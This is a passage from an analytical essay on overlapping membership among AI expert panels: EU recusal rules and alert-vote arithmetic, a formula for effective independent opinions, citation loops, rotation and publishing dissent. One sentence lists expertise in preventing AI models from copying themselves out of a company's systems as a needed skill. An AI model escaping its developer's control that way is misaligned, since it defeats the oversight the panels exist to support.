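The declaration form suggests that officials read the ban more narrowly. Applicants must answer a question about support for their employer, but under the accompanying guidance, a "yes" doesn't automatically disqualify them. The European Commission also appointed these experts in June 2026, after their employers' work with developers had become public. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in November 2025. So an employer's agreement probably doesn't trigger the ban by itself, although the later agreements go further than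 anything the officials could have considered in June.

Under the guidance, officials may still exclude an expert with a conflict from particular meetings or from drafting an opinion, and may require the expert to stay out of a discussion or vote. These powers partly make up for the lack of a recusal provision in the Regulation. Members must also submit a new form when their circumstances change, so officials should have learned of the November agreements.

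Recusals could make it harder for the panel to issue alerts about dangerous models. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, not of the votes cast. If that means all 60 members, then when Hobbhahn, Stix and Wijk recuse themselves, 31 of the remaining 57 would have to agree. Each recusal would have the same effect as a vote against the alert, which would help the company under discussion. The panel could avoid this in its rules of procedure only if the Regulation allows it to count recused members differently.

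### How many independent opinions does a panel have?

Averaging the estimates of 40 experts works well when some guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. But if the experts share a mistake, as when a panel relies on trials that left out a side effect, the average will contain it too, and adding 40 more experts who share the mistake won't correct it.

A formula expresses this. Let *n* be the number of experts, and let *v* be the variance of each expert's error, which measures how widely their errors spread. The correlation *r* measures how closely two experts' errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. The variance of the sum of all the errors is *nv* for the individual experts plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rv* for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

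*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

An average of *k* independent experts would have a variance of *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 40 members and a correlation of 0.2, that is 40 divided by 8.8, or about 4.5.

| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Index reviewers) | 7 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
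| 40 (UN panel) | 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 60 (EU panel) | 60 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 99 (UN and EU panels together) | 99 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit for any size | None | 20 | 5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size has fewer than five effective opinions. Expanding the UN panel from 40 to 60 members would add only about 0.1 of an opinion, while halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise the figure from 4.5 to 8.2. An organiser who can recruit only a few more people should therefore seek people who make different mistakes, such as those who have read different evidence or were trained in a different tradition.

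The row for both panels together is the most relevant to overlap. If the same correlation holds between the panels as within them, agreement between the UN and EU panels is hardly stronger evidence than the opinion of either one alone. Removing Bengio from one panel would barely change that result. Shared evidence, training and funding could affect all 99 experts, and are harder to see than a shared member.

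The value of 0.2 is an illustrative assumption, and the real correlation could be much lower or higher. It can't be estimated from how often members agree, either. If 40 experts agree that a model can write working computer viruses, the most likely reason may be that the model can do so. Because the formula concerns errors, measuring *r* would require asking members many questions with checkable answers, such as what score a model will get on a particular test next June, and seeing whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

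The formula is also less useful for some of a panel's hardest decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable. No later measurement can show that a member's answer was wrong, so there are no errors to correlate. For these questions, a panel needs members with different values, and the number of independent opinions isn't the right measure.

Finally, the formula gives every member equal weight, but a strong chair can have more influence than the others. If a panel had 40 members whose errors were unrelated, but the chair had a fifth of the total influence and the others shared the rest equally, the panel would have about 18 effective opinions instead of 40. Overlap among the most influential members can therefore matter more than the number of shared members suggests, especially for the Safety Report, whose chair chose the writers and has ultimate responsibility for the text.

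### What the overlap costs

Overlapping panels may cite each other and make a single finding look like several. METR publishes a graph of the length of tasks AI agents can complete, which 80,000 Hours calls the most watched measure of AI progress. Suppose the Safety Report relied on that graph, the UN panel cited the Safety Report, and an EU panel member cited both in an alert. A reader would count three sources, but a flaw in METR's choice of tasks would affect them all.

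A shared leader can also carry the same priorities from one body to another. The 2026 Safety Report dropped several subjects from the first edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In the foreword, Bengio explained that a narrower scope would help the report complement the UN panel's work. If Tucker and colleagues are right that the UN panel's July report also covered everyday harms thinly, two bodies that Bengio leads or helps to lead left much the same gaps. But it was only the UN panel's first report, and 39 other people helped decide its contents.

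The Code's leaders face a more ordinary conflict. As members of the EU panel, they may have to judge their own work by advising on whether a company has met the Code's requirements or whether a requirement makes sense. The chest physicians' policy treated similar positions as intellectual conflicts.

### What the overlap saves

Those four people know why the Code's clauses are worded as they are, which arguments companies made against earlier versions, and which compromises they accepted. A new panel without them would have to reconstruct this from minutes and drafts. The panel can use their knowledge without giving them the final decision, for example by having them explain the text while some of the other 56 members write the opinion.

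Some of the skills that panels need are also scarce. The European Commission's call for applicants listed expertise in measuring the computing power used to train models, in preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's systems, and in how AI systems might conflict with one another. Staff at METR and Apollo Research are among the few people outside the developers who have closely examined unreleased models. A panel that excluded all such evaluators might depend more on the developers' own engineers.

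However, a shortage of experts can become an excuse for appointing the same people repeatedly. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats. Many were probably unsuitable, but the UN and EU still filled 100 panel seats with 99 people. It is harder to argue that only one person could co-chair the UN panel, chair the Safety Report and lead a Code working group, unless those roles require fame as well as knowledge. Fame helps to get governments' attention, but a less famous co-chair could have gained that attention by doing the job.

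### When panels with different members draw on the same sources

In medicine, panels that share evidence can still disagree. The Canadian breast-screening panel took its comparison of screening schedules from the American review but gave different advice. RAND's repeated panels on hysterectomy also disagreed with one another quite often, even though they used the same method and mix of specialties. Either result would be unlikely if experts in one field repeated a common view.

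But one person can also carry a view from one guideline to another. The chest physicians' former lead author may have done this when they went on to lead a Canadian guide. A doctor who found similar advice in the older American guideline and the Canadian one might have thought that two organisations had reached it separately, and would have had to compare the author lists to find out.

Maps of who has published with whom can make such connections easier to find. Researchers draw a line between two people for each paper they wrote together, then look for clusters and for people who connect them. For the AI panels, such a map would probably reveal more than a list of employers, since close collaborators often work at different universities. It could still mislead, because people named on the same paper may disagree. A map that joined everyone named on the Safety Report would make Geoffrey Hinton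 and Arvind Narayanan look like allies. Both are senior advisers to the report, but Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Narayanan is sceptical of such forecasts.

A better map of co-authorship would leave out publications with dozens of contributors and give more weight to repeated work in small teams. Researchers could then use members' recorded opinions to check whether co-authors agree more often than members who haven't worked together. If they don't, organisers could worry less about drawing experts from a small pool. Much more frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because working together may have shaped the co-authors' views, or they may have chosen collaborators who already thought like them.

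### Rotation, open calls and reserve lists

The simplest way to stop the same people from dominating is to limit how long they serve. EU panel members have two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew without limit. The chair's term can be renewed only once, so nobody can lead the panel for more than four years in a row. A term limit on one panel wouldn't affect someone who moves to another, nor would it stop someone from leading several bodies at once. To discourage simultaneous leadership, appointing authorities would need to ask which other panels a candidate already leads and count those roles against the candidate.

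Replacing all of a panel's members at once would lose the experience that makes overlap useful. If a third left each year, the panel could bring in new people and still have members who remembered earlier decisions. But new members may not bring different opinions. If one Cambridge researcher replaced another from the same centre, the panel would be no more independent than before.

The EU's reserve list has this weakness because the people on it answered the same advertisement and met the same criteria as the members they might replace. When appointing a replacement, the European Commission must aim for continuity of expertise, geographical representation and gender balance. It does not have to check whether the replacement shares an employer or funder with several existing members, though it could do so using the declarations it already collects.

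An open call widens the pool of experts only if its criteria admit a wider range of people. The EU's call required proven scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. That is reasonable for a scientific panel, but it favours people the field already recognises. An experienced aircraft accident investigator, for example, might know a great deal about how companies hide safety problems but have no publications on AI. The panel can hear from such people at a public hearing, which the chair may request if at least three members want one, but they wouldn't have a vote.

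### Publishing disagreement

If a panel publishes only its conclusion, readers can't tell whether its members disagreed. The Regulation doesn't require the EU panel to publish its vote count or a minority opinion, so readers might not know whether an alert passed by 31 votes to 29 or by 60 to none. The recommendations the panel must publish can also omit confidential business information. A minority opinion would be especially useful when a panel has many connected members, because it would show that someone had challenged the majority and let readers judge the challenge.

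Publishing dissent has disadvantages. A company facing an investigation would quote the 29 members who voted against the alert, and might lobby them before the next vote. Members who know they will be named may also avoid an unpopular position, or exaggerate a small disagreement to attract attention. The panel could reduce these problems by publishing the vote count and the minority's reasons without names, but then readers couldn't check whether the dissenters had ties to the company.

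The Index has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute averages its seven reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. With four points for an A, two for a C and none for an F, seven Cs average 2.0, and so do three As, a C and three Fs. The average therefore doesn't show whether reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or disagreed sharply about what safety requires. Seven reviewers grading nine companies in six areas would produce up to 378 grades. If the institute published them under code numbers instead of names, researchers could see how similar the reviewers' judgements were, and whether the two from Mila agreed with each other more than with the rest.
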